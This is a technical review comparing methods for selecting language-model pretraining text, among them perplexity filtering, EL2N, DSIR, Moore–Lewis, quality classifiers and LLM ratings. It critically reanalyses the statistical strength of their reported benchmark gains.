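Half of the tasks don't support any conclusion, because EL2N's lead over perplexity on MRPC, RTE and WNLI is smaller than the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs. RTE and WNLI have two possible answers, and most models score close to 50%, about the same as random guessing. On MRPC, about two thirds of the sentence pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "yes" would beat every model in the table.

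On the other three tasks, EL2N's lead looks larger than chance. With five runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a difference above about 0.6 points is unlikely to come from variation in fine-tuning alone. EL2N leads by 1.89 points on QNLI, 0.77 on SST-2 and 0.65 on QQP, where the standard deviation is much lower.

However, all five fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained model, so their standard deviation leaves out variation between pretraining runs. EL2N's scores on QNLI suggest that this variation, or some other irregularity, was large:

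| Share of the pool kept | EL2N | Perplexity (52 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.00 | 66.74 |
| 50% | 62.43 | 66.00 |
| 30% | 68.63 | 65.89 |
| 10% | 65.34 | 66.52 |

EL2N's score falls by 4.6 points, rises by 6.2 and then falls by 3.3 as the selection rate declines. A simple effect of the amount of text would not produce this pattern, and the other methods' scores stay within 1.5 points. Taking the best of four results also favours the method whose results vary most. Across the six tasks and four selection rates, selecting by perplexity beats training on the full pool in 17 of 24 cases, compared with 15 for EL2N, 13 for memorization and 10 for random selection.

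The GLUE results therefore don't support the claim that perplexity is better than EL2N, though they don't establish that EL2N is better either. They also contradict the paper's statement that selection consistently improves performance across all tasks. On SST-2, for instance, three of the four perplexity-selected corpora did worse than the full pool.

### Whether the reference model has to be large

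Marion and colleagues concluded from the results on held-out text that larger models rank text better. Ankner and colleagues, whose team included Marion, later improved benchmark scores using a reference model with only 125 million parameters. That model was similar in size and training to the fully trained small reference model in the earlier experiments, so it was probably about as capable.

The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Selection with the 125-million-parameter model also worsened held-out perplexity, so it would have failed as well if judged by that measure alone. Ankner and colleagues attribute their different conclusion about small reference models to measuring benchmark performance.

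A benchmark gain therefore does not require a large reference model, though a large one might produce a larger gain. Ankner and colleagues used one size of reference model throughout, and Marion and colleagues varied the size but ran no few-shot tests, so neither set of experiments shows how much benchmark accuracy a 52-billion-parameter reference model would add.

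## DSIR: resampling text to resemble a target

Unlike perplexity and EL2N, DSIR compares each text with a target set. Xie and colleagues adapted it from importance resampling, a statistical technique that turns a sample from one distribution into an approximate sample from another. The technique draws each item with a probability proportional to its frequency in the wanted distribution divided by its frequency in the available one. Almost every document is unique, so this ratio can't be estimated directly for whole documents. Xie and colleagues estimate it from words and word pairs, which recur across documents.

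### From text to a weight

The procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the raw pool into pieces of 128 words. The Pile gives about 1.7 billion pieces.
2. List the single words and the pairs of neighbouring words in each piece. "Rivers flood towns" gives five entries: "rivers", "flood", "towns", "rivers flood" and "flood towns".
3. Hash each entry, which means passing it to a fixed function that returns one of 10,000 bucket numbers. Each piece becomes a list of 10,000 counts, most of them zero.
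4. Add up the counts over the target set and divide by their total to get each bucket's frequency there. Do the same for a sample of the raw pool.
5. Give each piece a weight, which is its probability under the target frequencies divided by its probability under the raw frequencies.
6. Sample pieces without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Hashing keeps the frequency table small even though a large corpus contains many millions of different word pairs. But it also makes unrelated entries share a bucket and therefore a frequency.

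If pⱼ is the frequency of bucket j in the target set, qⱼ its frequency in the raw pool and cⱼ its count in the document, the weight is

w = (p₁/q₁)^c₁ × (p₂/q₂)^c₂ × …

Suppose there are only three buckets, with target frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and raw frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. A document with counts of 3, 1 and 0 has a weight of 2.5³ × 1 = 15.6. A document with counts of 1, 1 and 2 has a weight of 2.5 × 1 × 0.4² = 0.4.

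### Sampling by adding noise

Drawing 100 million documents one at a time, and recalculating all the probabilities after each draw, would be slow. Xie and colleagues instead use a shortcut called the Gumbel top-k method. For each document, it picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds the noise −ln(−ln u) to the logarithm of the document's weight. It then keeps the k documents with the largest sums. This gives each possible selection the same probability as drawing the documents one by one.

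The table shows one such draw. Document C is document B repeated twice.

| Document | Counts | Weight | Log-weight | Random number | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0 | 15.6 | 2.75 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.56 |
| B | 1, 1, 2 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| C | 2, 2, 4 | 0.16 | −1.83 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −1.47 |

With k = 2, the program keeps A and B. Over many draws, A would have the largest sum about 96.5% of the time, B 2.5% and C 1%.

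### Sampling compared with keeping the top scores

Xie and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why DSIR samples by weight instead of keeping the examples with the highest weights. In their example, 90% of the flips in the raw pool are heads, and the aim is to select ten that look like flips of a fair coin. Heads are too common in the pool, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, while each tail gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Keeping the ten flips with the highest weights would select ten tails. In simulations, sampling by weight selected 44% heads on average from a pool of 100 flips, 47% from 200 and 50% from 500.

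Xie and colleagues also prove that the selected features follow the target distribution as the pool grows without limit, provided the weights are correct. The pool must be much larger than the selection. For example, you can't choose 50 coin flips with equal numbers of heads and tails from a pool of 100 that has only ten tails. For general-purpose models, Xie and colleagues kept about 6% of the Pile's pieces, but many developers keep a much larger share of their pool.

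Sampling may also make less difference for text than for coins. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so it often reverses the order of heads and tails, whose log-weights differ by only 2.2. A piece of 128 words has 255 entries. If each were an independent draw from the raw frequencies in the three-bucket example, the log-weights of such pieces would have a standard deviation of about 11. The noise would then matter mainly for pieces close to the cut-off, and sampling would select mostly the same text as keeping the top scores.

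The weights are probably more spread out for real text, because words tend to repeat within a page. A page that mentions a river once is likely to mention it again, but the formula counts each mention as independent evidence. This makes the weights too extreme, so the proof's assumption that they are correct doesn't hold exactly.

### Moore–Lewis selection

Keeping the highest DSIR weights is close to an older method. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted to find sentences in a large news archive that would help model a specialised kind of text. They trained one n-gram model on the specialised text and another on a random sample of the archive, and scored each sentence by

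score = average loss per word under the specialised model − average loss per word under the archive model

They kept the sentences with the lowest scores. A DSIR log-weight is the same kind of difference, but with the sign reversed and multiplied by the number of entries in the text.

As in CoLoR-Filter, subtracting the second model's loss corrects for how predictable a sentence is in general. Moore and Lewis tested the correction by using European Parliament speeches as the specialised text and selecting sentences from an archive of 3.4 billion tokens. They trained new n-gram models on the selected sentences and measured the models' perplexity on other speeches.

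| Selection | Share of the archive | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 100% | 135 |
| Lowest loss under the specialised model alone | 36% | 124 |
| Sentences whose removal most harms predictions of the speeches | 21% | 111 |
| Lowest difference in loss | under 7% | 101 |

These are the best results for each method, and all three beat training on the whole archive. Selecting by the difference in loss produced the best model and used the least text. The test measured only how well a model trained on the selected text predicts the target text, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose model would benefit.

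Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, points out that the highest-ranked sentences may not cover the target, because a thousand near-identical sentences could all score well and still leave out most of the target's vocabulary. Axelrod instead adds one sentence at a time, choosing the one that most improves a simple word-frequency model's predictions of the target. Repeating a word that the selected text already contains often improves those predictions little, so the method moves on to words that are still missing. DSIR keeps each document's weight the same whatever else it selects, and relies on sampling for variety.

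### Why long documents get extreme weights

In the three-bucket example, documents B and C have the same content in the same proportions, but C is twice as long and has a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.4 for B. This is because every extra entry multiplies the weight again. Doubling document A instead raises its weight, from 15.6 to 244.

Most documents in a pool resemble B more than A. An entry drawn at random from the example's pool changes the log-weight by

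0.2 × ln 2.5 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.5 × ln 0.4 = −0.27

on average. This average is always negative when the two sets of frequencies differ. A typical document with ten entries therefore has a weight of about 0.06, and one with 100 entries has a weight of about one trillionth. The few long documents that closely match the target get enormous weights, but among ordinary documents the short ones win.

Kim and colleagues encountered this length bias when they applied DSIR to whole web pages from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. To collect 70 billion tokens from each, they had to select about 300 million DCLM documents, averaging only about 230 tokens, and 220 million FineWeb-Edu documents, averaging about 320. Xie and colleagues largely avoided the bias because their pieces all had 128 words.

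Dividing the log-weight by the number of entries fixes this. Document A then scores 0.69, while B and C both score −0.23. Moore and Lewis had already divided by length for this reason. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, they found that sentence length had a correlation of −0.92 with the undivided score and 0.04 with the divided score. Selecting by the undivided score was not significantly better than selecting at random.

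Kim and colleagues tested length normalisation by training a model with 1.34 billion parameters on text selected from DCLM, using seven benchmarks as the target. Average benchmark accuracy was 58.3% with random text, 59.4% with ordinary DSIR and 62.9% with length-normalised DSIR, all with the same training seed. The length-normalised version also kept the highest-scoring documents instead of sampling, so normalisation may not explain the whole improvement. It probably explains most of the gain, because the noise from sampling has little effect on how long documents rank.

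A length-normalised score is not a ratio of probabilities, so the proof about matching the target doesn't apply to it. Kim and colleagues' repaired version is effectively Moore–Lewis selection with hashed counts. Cutting documents into equal pieces preserves the original weights but separates passages that belong together.

### Results on GLUE

Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the target set but took 96% of the selected text from other sources, so that DSIR would not simply select more Wikipedia articles and books. They trained a model with the BERT-base architecture on each corpus for 26 billion tokens, about four passes over it, and then fine-tuned the model on eight GLUE tasks with five seeds.

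The main baseline was a quality classifier of the kind used for GPT-3. This method keeps a text if its score exceeds a threshold with random noise added. The table separates two tasks from the rest: RTE, judging whether one sentence implies another, and CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Selection | All eight tasks | RTE | CoLA | Other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.25 | 67.37 | 49.41 | 87.53 |
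| Classifier, noisy threshold | 79.85 | 68.59 | 48.17 | 87.00 |
| Classifier, top scores | 81.47 | 70.04 | 53.02 | 88.11 |
| DSIR, top scores | 81.38 | 72.49 | 49.90 | 88.11 |
| DSIR, sampling | **82.30** | **75.09** | **54.00** | **88.22** |

DSIR beats random selection by 2.05 points on average, but three quarters of the gain comes from RTE and CoLA. These are also the noisiest tasks, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 and 3.7 points between fine-tuning runs. DSIR also beats random selection on each of the other six tasks, by an average of 0.7 points, so it probably helps, though by less than the overall average suggests.

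The evidence for sampling is weaker. Sampling beats keeping the top-scoring text by 0.92 points across all eight tasks, but by only 0.11 points without RTE and CoLA, and it does worse on four tasks. The classifier and DSIR perform almost equally when both keep their top-scoring text, so the classifier's poor result with a noisy threshold seems to come from the threshold rather than from its scores.

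The training recipes also differed. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model except the one trained on the DSIR sample, whose training failed at that rate, so they lowered it to 0.0008. Wang and colleagues experimented with two learning rates and found that a similarly small change can reverse the ranking of two corpora. The reported standard deviations cover only fine-tuning.

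The random control came from the unfiltered Pile, while DSIR and the classifier chose from the 52% of pieces left after simple rules removed those that were very short, very long, repetitive or full of numbers. This filtering probably doesn't explain DSIR's gain, because the classifier with a noisy threshold chose from the same filtered pieces and still did no better than random selection.

A change of sources more likely explains part of it. Xie and colleagues found that DSIR selected mostly formal web text, especially from Pile-CC, while the random sample contained a lot of code and technical notation. Perplexity-based selection moved the Pile's mix in the same direction. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Ankner and colleagues report a random control with the same share of each source.

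Xie and colleagues also continued training an existing BERT model on the same corpora. Its GLUE average rose from 83.43 to 83.59 with random text and to 83.99 with DSIR. The smaller gain is unsurprising, since BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and books.

BERT-style models learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and are not designed to continue a prompt. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models, so their results don't establish that DSIR improves few-shot performance. Other researchers have since tested DSIR without fine-tuning in decoder models, which predict the next token, and the results were mixed.

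### DSIR and text chosen by experts

Selecting text for a specialised target is a more natural use of the method, because the developer knows what the model is for. Xie and colleagues tested eight classification tasks, two each from computer science papers, biomedicine, news and reviews. The target set for each task was its own training examples without the labels. They trained RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, further on 25 million pieces of text selected from the Pile, then fine-tuned it on the task with five random seeds. For comparison, they fine-tuned models that earlier researchers had trained further on hand-picked collections for each of the four fields.

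The scores are averages of F1, a measure that combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct cases found.

| Text for further training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.20 |
| Random | 82.58 |
| Classifier, noisy threshold | 82.88 |
| Classifier, sampling by weight | 83.15 |
| Chosen by experts | 83.46 |
| DSIR, single words only | 83.50 |
| Classifier, top scores | 83.65 |
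| DSIR | **83.76** |

DSIR's lead of 0.30 points over the expert-chosen text is too small to show that it is better. Among individual tasks, the lead clearly exceeds the variation between runs only on ChemProt, which covers interactions between chemicals and proteins. DSIR scored 85.51 on that task and the expert-chosen text scored 84.17. DSIR also had the advantage of a separate corpus for each task, while the experts chose one collection per field. Still, a developer could use DSIR to get about the same result from a general corpus without a specialist's help.

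These experiments don't show that sampling is better than a fixed cut-off. With the same classifier, sampling text by weight did half a point worse than keeping the top-scoring text. Xie and colleagues suggest that variety may matter less when the target is narrow.

### What happens with the wrong target

Xie and colleagues also tested each of the eight selected corpora on each of the eight tasks. Choosing the worst corpus for each task instead of the matching one lowered F1 by 6% on average. F1 fell most, by 30%, on HyperPartisan, a small set of news articles labelled for political bias.

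When the corpus was selected for the other task in the same field, the average F1 was 82.9, slightly above the 82.58 for random text. When it was selected for a task in a different field, the average was 81.2, lower than with no further training, so a badly chosen target can make the model worse.

The damage depended on the target. Corpora selected to resemble computer science papers worked best on other fields, and those selected to resemble product and film reviews worked worst. The computer science corpora contained text from the widest range of sources in the Pile, which may explain why they worked best. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model would do better to choose a broad target.

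### Closeness to the target and accuracy

A cheap way to check a selected corpus would be to measure how close it is to the target before training anything. Xie and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from predicting the target's entries with another corpus's frequencies. It is zero when the frequencies are identical. They then compute

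KL reduction = KL(target, random text) − KL(target, selected text)

In the three-bucket example, the divergence between the target and the pool is 0.27. If the selected text had frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence between the target and the selected text would be 0.03, a reduction of 0.24.

KL reduction had a correlation of 0.82 with average F1 across eight methods of choosing text for the specialised tasks. With only eight data points, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.97. Half of the methods are versions of DSIR, and all eight F1 averages lie within 1.2 points of one another. Xie and colleagues recommend the measure as a sanity check, which seems about right, since one could use it to identify a very bad selection but not to choose reliably between two good ones.

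Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found much less of a connection. They tested whether models do better on tasks whose text resembles their pretraining corpus, using BIG-bench Lite tasks, three models and several measures of similarity, including word-pair frequencies, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and perplexity. None of the 30 correlations was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The strongest was −0.67, between word-pair divergence and the accuracy of the model Flan-T5 XL, which is in the expected direction. The measures did not correlate significantly with one another either.

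The two results are compatible. Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks, and some tasks are hard however familiar their wording is. For example, models could classify forum posts as being about bicycles or computer science theory, but their accuracy was about chance when classifying whether posts were made before or after noon. When Yauney and colleagues kept the task the same and translated its text into other languages, accuracy did increase with similarity to the mostly English pretraining corpus. Selection with DSIR also keeps the task fixed and changes the corpus, so their negative result is not strong evidence against it.

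However, the earlier research from which Xie and colleagues took their eight specialised tasks found no correlation between vocabulary overlap and fine-tuned performance. The result appears only in a footnote, without figures, so it's hard to weigh against the 0.82, but it is another reason not to treat that correlation as settled.

### Beyond word counts

Counts of words and word pairs carry little information about order or meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same words and share three of their four pairs, so DSIR gives them nearly the same weight. "Doctor" and "physician" usually fall into unrelated buckets despite their similar meaning. Pairs capture some word order, but adding them to single words raised average F1 on the specialised tasks by only 0.26 points.

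Embeddings can place texts with similar meanings close together even when they share few words. Xie and colleagues built a version of DSIR that represents each text as an embedding of 384 numbers. Embeddings can't be counted in buckets, so they fitted a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians to the raw pool and a mixture of 50 to the target set, and used the ratio of the two densities as the weight. This version averaged 81.40 on GLUE, better than random selection but 0.90 points below ordinary DSIR. Again, most of the difference comes from RTE and CoLA.

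Gu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*, proposed combining the two kinds of weight:

w = (word-count weight)^α × (embedding weight)^(1 − α)

At α = 1 this is ordinary DSIR, and at α = 0 it uses only embeddings. Only α = 0 was tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether a combination works. Ordinary DSIR did better on five of six GLUE tasks, and the embedding version did better on the other.

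Even this comparison between DSIR and embeddings is very weak, because the two corpora were about 97% identical. Gu and colleagues lacked the computing power to select a whole corpus with embeddings, so they used embeddings to replace only 47,000 of the 1.7 million texts that DSIR had selected. Differences between the resulting models are probably mostly due to chance, and on CoLA the standard deviation was about 10 points. On average, both models beat random selection, which is modest support for DSIR but not for embeddings.

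The choice of embedding could also matter. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, compared several embeddings on the Pile. For each embedding, they grouped texts that it placed close together, kept one text from each group, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of the kept text. The table gives scores averaged over 23 tasks and three pretraining runs, with one solved example in the prompt.

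| Embedding | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 |
| BERT | 53.07 |
| Average of a small language model's token vectors | 53.13 |
| Gecko, made for search | 53.30 |
| Final layer of the same small language model | **53.83** |

The small model had 200 million parameters and was trained on random text from the Pile. Its final layer gave the best result and also grouped texts with similar training losses better than the ready-made embeddings did. Averaging its token vectors ignores word order but scored within 0.2 points of Gecko. More than half of Gecko's gain over random selection came from LAMBADA, a single task that involves predicting the last word of a passage.

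The conference abstract of *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* concludes that off-the-shelf embeddings are poorly suited to selecting pretraining text. The preprint's scores support a milder conclusion, since every embedding beat random selection and Gecko came second. The scores do suggest that a neural version of DSIR should take its features from a model trained on the raw pool. Both neural versions so far used the same general-purpose sentence encoder instead. Sam and colleagues used similarity to remove redundant texts, not to match a target, so whether better features would improve DSIR remains untested.

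## How the scores rank when no benchmark guides the selection

Perplexity, DSIR and learned quality ratings can all select text without using the benchmarks researchers later use to test the model. In studies that compare these methods under the same training recipe, ratings from a language model usually do best. But many of the differences are no larger than chance variation, and perplexity's rank among the methods depends heavily on which perplexity range the researchers kept.

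The largest comparison, *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026), used 220 pretraining runs to test ratings from a language model against perplexity, DSIR and methods that aim for variety. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) rated text on four separate qualities and compared the resulting selections with those made using perplexity and DSIR. DCLM also began as a comparison of methods in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which ran 416 experiments, some of which tested perplexity filtering alongside a small classifier. The most recent results come from *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-2 models on text selected by all of these kinds of score.

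| Study | Raw pool (tokens) | Final models (parameters) | Token budget | Share kept | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues | C4, 184 billion | T5, 60 and 800 million | 524 billion | 10 to 80% | 111 tasks, after fine-tuning |
| Wettig and colleagues | SlimPajama, 260 billion | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 12% | 10 tasks, few-shot |
| Li and colleagues | Common Crawl, 0.47 to 15.7 trillion | 0.4 to 6.9 billion | 8 to 276 billion | Not fixed | 53 tasks, 22 of them in the main score |
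| Wang and colleagues | FineWeb, 3 trillion | GPT-2, 0.77 and 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1% | 10 tasks, zero-shot |

None of these studies tested EL2N, so its place in the ranking is unknown. Sachdeva and colleagues cite it but compare 22 other methods: random selection, ten versions of perplexity with different reference models, six versions of language-model rating, DSIR, a quality classifier and three methods that aim for variety.

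### How a language model rates text

Sachdeva and colleagues call their rating method Ask-LLM. A program inserts each document into a prompt that asks whether it contains informative signal for pretraining a language model. The prompt defines an informative text as one that is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful content. The score is the probability that the rating model gives to the answer "yes":

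score = P("yes", given the prompt with the document in it)

The method keeps the highest-scoring documents. The rating models were Gemma-7B and five sizes of Flan-T5, all instruction-following Google models. Google later used a variant of the method to give low-quality text less weight in Gemma 3's training corpus.

Wettig and colleagues use comparisons between texts instead of a yes-or-no question:

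1. Show GPT-3.5 two passages of up to 512 tokens and ask which has more educational value. Repeat this for 250,000 pairs, showing each pair in both orders.
2. Train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to give every text a rating s, so that the probability of GPT-3.5 choosing text B over text A is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)).
3. Use this model to rate the whole pool.
4. Sample documents with probabilities proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is a number called the temperature.

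A difference of 1 between two ratings means GPT-3.5 would choose the higher-rated text about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. At τ = 2, a document rated 2 points higher is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn first. As τ approaches zero, the rule keeps only the top-rated documents, and a very large τ makes the selection random.

They repeated the procedure for writing style, for facts and trivia, and for the expertise a reader needs. They chose comparisons because GPT-3.5 was less reliable at giving grades. They also ranked ten documents by writing style themselves. GPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their order, compared with 0.61 for its grades from 1 to 10.

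The DCLM classifier is a fastText model that works from words and word pairs. It learns from examples and needs no judgements from a language model. Its training examples also come from *DataComp-LM*, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes them in detail. The good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. A high score therefore marks text that resembles a clear answer to a question, not necessarily an encyclopedia.

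### Differences from random selection

The table shows each method's average score minus that of random selection in the same experiment. Studies use different tests and scales, so the sizes of the differences can be compared only within a row. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters.

| Study and final model | Perplexity | DSIR | Classifier trained on examples | Language-model ratings |
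|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and colleagues, T5 Large, 10% kept | −2.8 (lowest kept) | −1.2 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| Wettig and colleagues, 1.3 billion | below +1.8 | below +1.8 | | +1.8 |
| *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 1.5 billion | +2.4 (middle kept) | +1.8 | +1.3 | |
| *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 137 million | +0.3 (middle kept) | +0.6 | +0.4 | |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Large, Muon | −0.7 (highest kept) | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
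| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, Muon | −0.5 (highest kept) | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Large, AdamW | −0.4 (highest kept) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 0.0 (highest kept) | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.2 |

The ratings in the first row come from Ask-LLM with Gemma-7B, and those in the other rows come from QuRating. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, the underlying averages are 40.29 for random selection, 39.82 for perplexity, 40.68 for DSIR and 40.72 for QuRating. For the last row, Wang and colleagues print averages of 40.02 for perplexity and 38.71 for QuRating, but the ten task scores beside each average 40.40 and 38.17. The table is based on these recalculated averages.

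Wettig and colleagues report the gain of 1.8 for educational value, their best criterion. Accuracy rose on all ten tasks, which would rarely happen by chance, and the model did about as well as one trained on randomly selected text for 50% more steps. They also kept each source's share the same as in the pool, so the gain can't come from replacing papers and code with web text. That replacement is probably why selection by perplexity worked on the Pile.

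The first row averages eight results from models trained on a tenth of C4. Several of these results appear below, along with "effective size", which is the size of T5 model that would reach the same scores if trained on all of C4. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate it from a curve fitted to T5 models of four sizes.

| Text kept | Effective size | SuperGLUE | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Question answering |
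|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million | 82.5 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 73.0 |
| Random 10% | 713 million | 82.3 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 71.5 |
| Perplexity, lowest 10% | 301 million | 80.2 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 60.9 |
| DSIR | 476 million | 81.7 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 65.0 |
| Classifier | 797 million | 83.6 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 65.4 |
| Ask-LLM | 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 78.2 |

Question answering accounts for much of the spread. Scores on it are 10.6 points lower with perplexity than with random text, and 6.7 points higher with Ask-LLM. Without question answering, the classifier's average would be slightly above that of random selection. Ask-LLM's lead also depends on keeping little text, since several other methods came close to it at selection rates of 60% and above.

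All of these scores were measured after fine-tuning. Sachdeva and colleagues say that the effect on few-shot and zero-shot performance is unclear, and that the results may not carry over to decoder-only models. T5 has a separate encoder that reads its input, unlike the decoder-only models that now dominate.

### Which differences are larger than chance

The 220 runs cover twenty-two methods at five selection rates and two model sizes, so Sachdeva and colleagues trained one T5 model per setting. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.4 points, two single runs would have to differ by more than about 1.1 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance variation. Perplexity's loss and Ask-LLM's gain would be well above that threshold, the classifier's loss would be below it, and DSIR's loss would be close to it.

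A side experiment gives a rough idea of the noise in the GPT-2 results. The selector that Wang and colleagues propose compresses gradients into short lists of numbers before comparing them. Longer lists should make the comparison slightly more accurate, so the results should improve a little or stay the same. But lists of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 numbers gave averages of 39.63, 40.25 and 39.34. Their standard deviation is about 0.5 points, which implies a threshold of about 1.3. Among the GPT-2 results in the table, only QuRating's loss of 2.2 points exceeds it.

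The ten benchmarks are also insensitive at this scale. Doubling the token budget with random text, from 30 to 60 billion, raised the average by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. With random text and Muon, GPT-2 XL scored close to chance or below it on four of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (does one text follow from another) | 33.98 | 33.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 47.91 | 50 |
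| ARC Challenge | 25.42 | 25 |
| WSC (also pronouns) | 36.54 | 50 |

Chance differences of a few answers on such tasks can change the average. The WSC scores are consistent with a test of 104 questions, where 36.54% is 38 correct answers and 38.46% is 40. With GPT-2 XL and Muon, DSIR's average is 0.39 points higher than random selection's, and about half of that difference comes from two more correct answers on WSC.

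WSC also inflates the headline result for OPUS, a selector proposed by Wang and colleagues and guided by text similar to the benchmarks. With GPT-2 XL and Muon, OPUS beat random selection by 1.46 points, but 1.15 of those points came from raising WSC accuracy to 48.08%, which is still worse than guessing. In the other three settings, OPUS beat random selection by 0.5, 2.1 and 0.7 points.

### The part of the perplexity ranking that each study kept

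Sachdeva and colleagues kept the text with the lowest perplexity, as did Li and colleagues. Wettig and colleagues also describe perplexity filtering as choosing text to which a language model assigns high probability. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text is probably the worst choice for web text, as it was for Ankner and colleagues on Dolma.

Examples from C4 suggest why. Some of the low-perplexity pages that Sachdeva and colleagues show contain questions without answers, and others repeat common phrases. The filter would discard a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester, which received a high perplexity, probably because it combines words in unusual but correct ways.

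A larger reference model did not solve the problem. As the final model grew from 60 to 800 million parameters, larger rating models became more useful for Ask-LLM, but larger reference models did not become more useful for perplexity. At most selection rates, Ask-LLM with the second-smallest Flan-T5 as its rating model beat perplexity computed with every size of T5. Marion and colleagues did get better results from larger reference models, but they were keeping the middle or the top of the ranking.

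Wang and colleagues used perplexity in the opposite direction. At each training step, they computed the current model's loss on a group of candidate texts and trained on those with the highest loss. They cite Ankner and colleagues for this rule, but Ankner and colleagues scored the text once, before training, with a separate reference model, and found that selecting the highest-perplexity text worked best only on the Pile. Selecting the highest-loss text also keeps text that no model can predict.

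Perplexity did well when researchers kept the middle of its ranking. It beat DSIR and a classifier with the larger model in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, and it beat random selection by 2 points in *ScalingFilter*. Its last place against Ask-LLM is therefore due more to the retention rule than to the score. A fair test would compare Ask-LLM with the middle of the perplexity ranking, but neither Sachdeva and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran one.

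### DSIR and a classifier with the same target

DSIR and a quality classifier can learn from the same target sample of good text, so researchers can compare the methods themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues used Wikipedia and a collection of books as the target for both methods. The classifier did better on seven of the eight measures, leading by 1.9 points on SuperGLUE and 2.3 on SQuAD, a reading test. DSIR led only on reasoning, by 2 points.

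The two methods ranked the documents very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.10 across 500,000 documents, even though both use words and word pairs and had the same target. Document length may explain this, since DSIR gives long pages extreme weights and C4 pages vary greatly in length. If so, dividing the log-weight by length, as Kim and colleagues did, would bring the rankings closer together and might remove some of DSIR's disadvantage.

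Neither the classifier nor DSIR is reliably better when both learn from the same target text. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, where they again did so, DSIR was slightly ahead at both model sizes. On GLUE, Xie and colleagues found almost no difference when both methods kept their top-scoring text.

The choice of examples seems to matter more. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens and found that five-shot accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35% to 44% depending on details of the filtering model. A simple classifier using words and word pairs did best among those they tried, provided that they chose its examples carefully. Smaller models were a good guide to results at this scale, with a correlation of 0.956 between the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models across ten ways of selecting text.

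### Selecting for variety

Some methods ignore quality and try to cover the pool evenly. Sachdeva and colleagues propose one called Density sampling, which represents each document as 768 numbers that reflect its content. It estimates how crowded the space around each document is, then samples documents with probabilities inversely proportional to that crowding. It will therefore probably keep an unusual page and drop one that closely resembles thousands of others.

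At 10% of C4, Density sampling had an effective size of 802 million parameters, compared with 713 million for random selection, but its plain average over the eight measures was 0.1 points lower. The two summaries can rank methods differently because effective size is a median over tasks. Another method, which groups similar documents and removes those closest to the centre of each group, did 2.1 points worse than random selection, which suggests that typical documents are worth keeping.

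Random selection was hard to beat. Training on a random tenth of C4, repeated about 28 times, scored only 0.3 points lower on the same average than training on the full pool. A random sample keeps the pool's variety, which a strict quality rule can reduce.

Wettig and colleagues saw this loss when they trained models on only the highest-rated documents. Those models did very well on some tasks and poorly on others, while sampling at τ = 2 gave more even results. The same loss may explain QuRating's bad result with GPT-2 XL and AdamW. Wang and colleagues used each static score to choose a fixed 1% of their pool, far less than the 12% that Wettig and colleagues sampled. In Wang and colleagues' test, HellaSwag accuracy was 34.66 with QuRating and 46.63 with randomly selected text.

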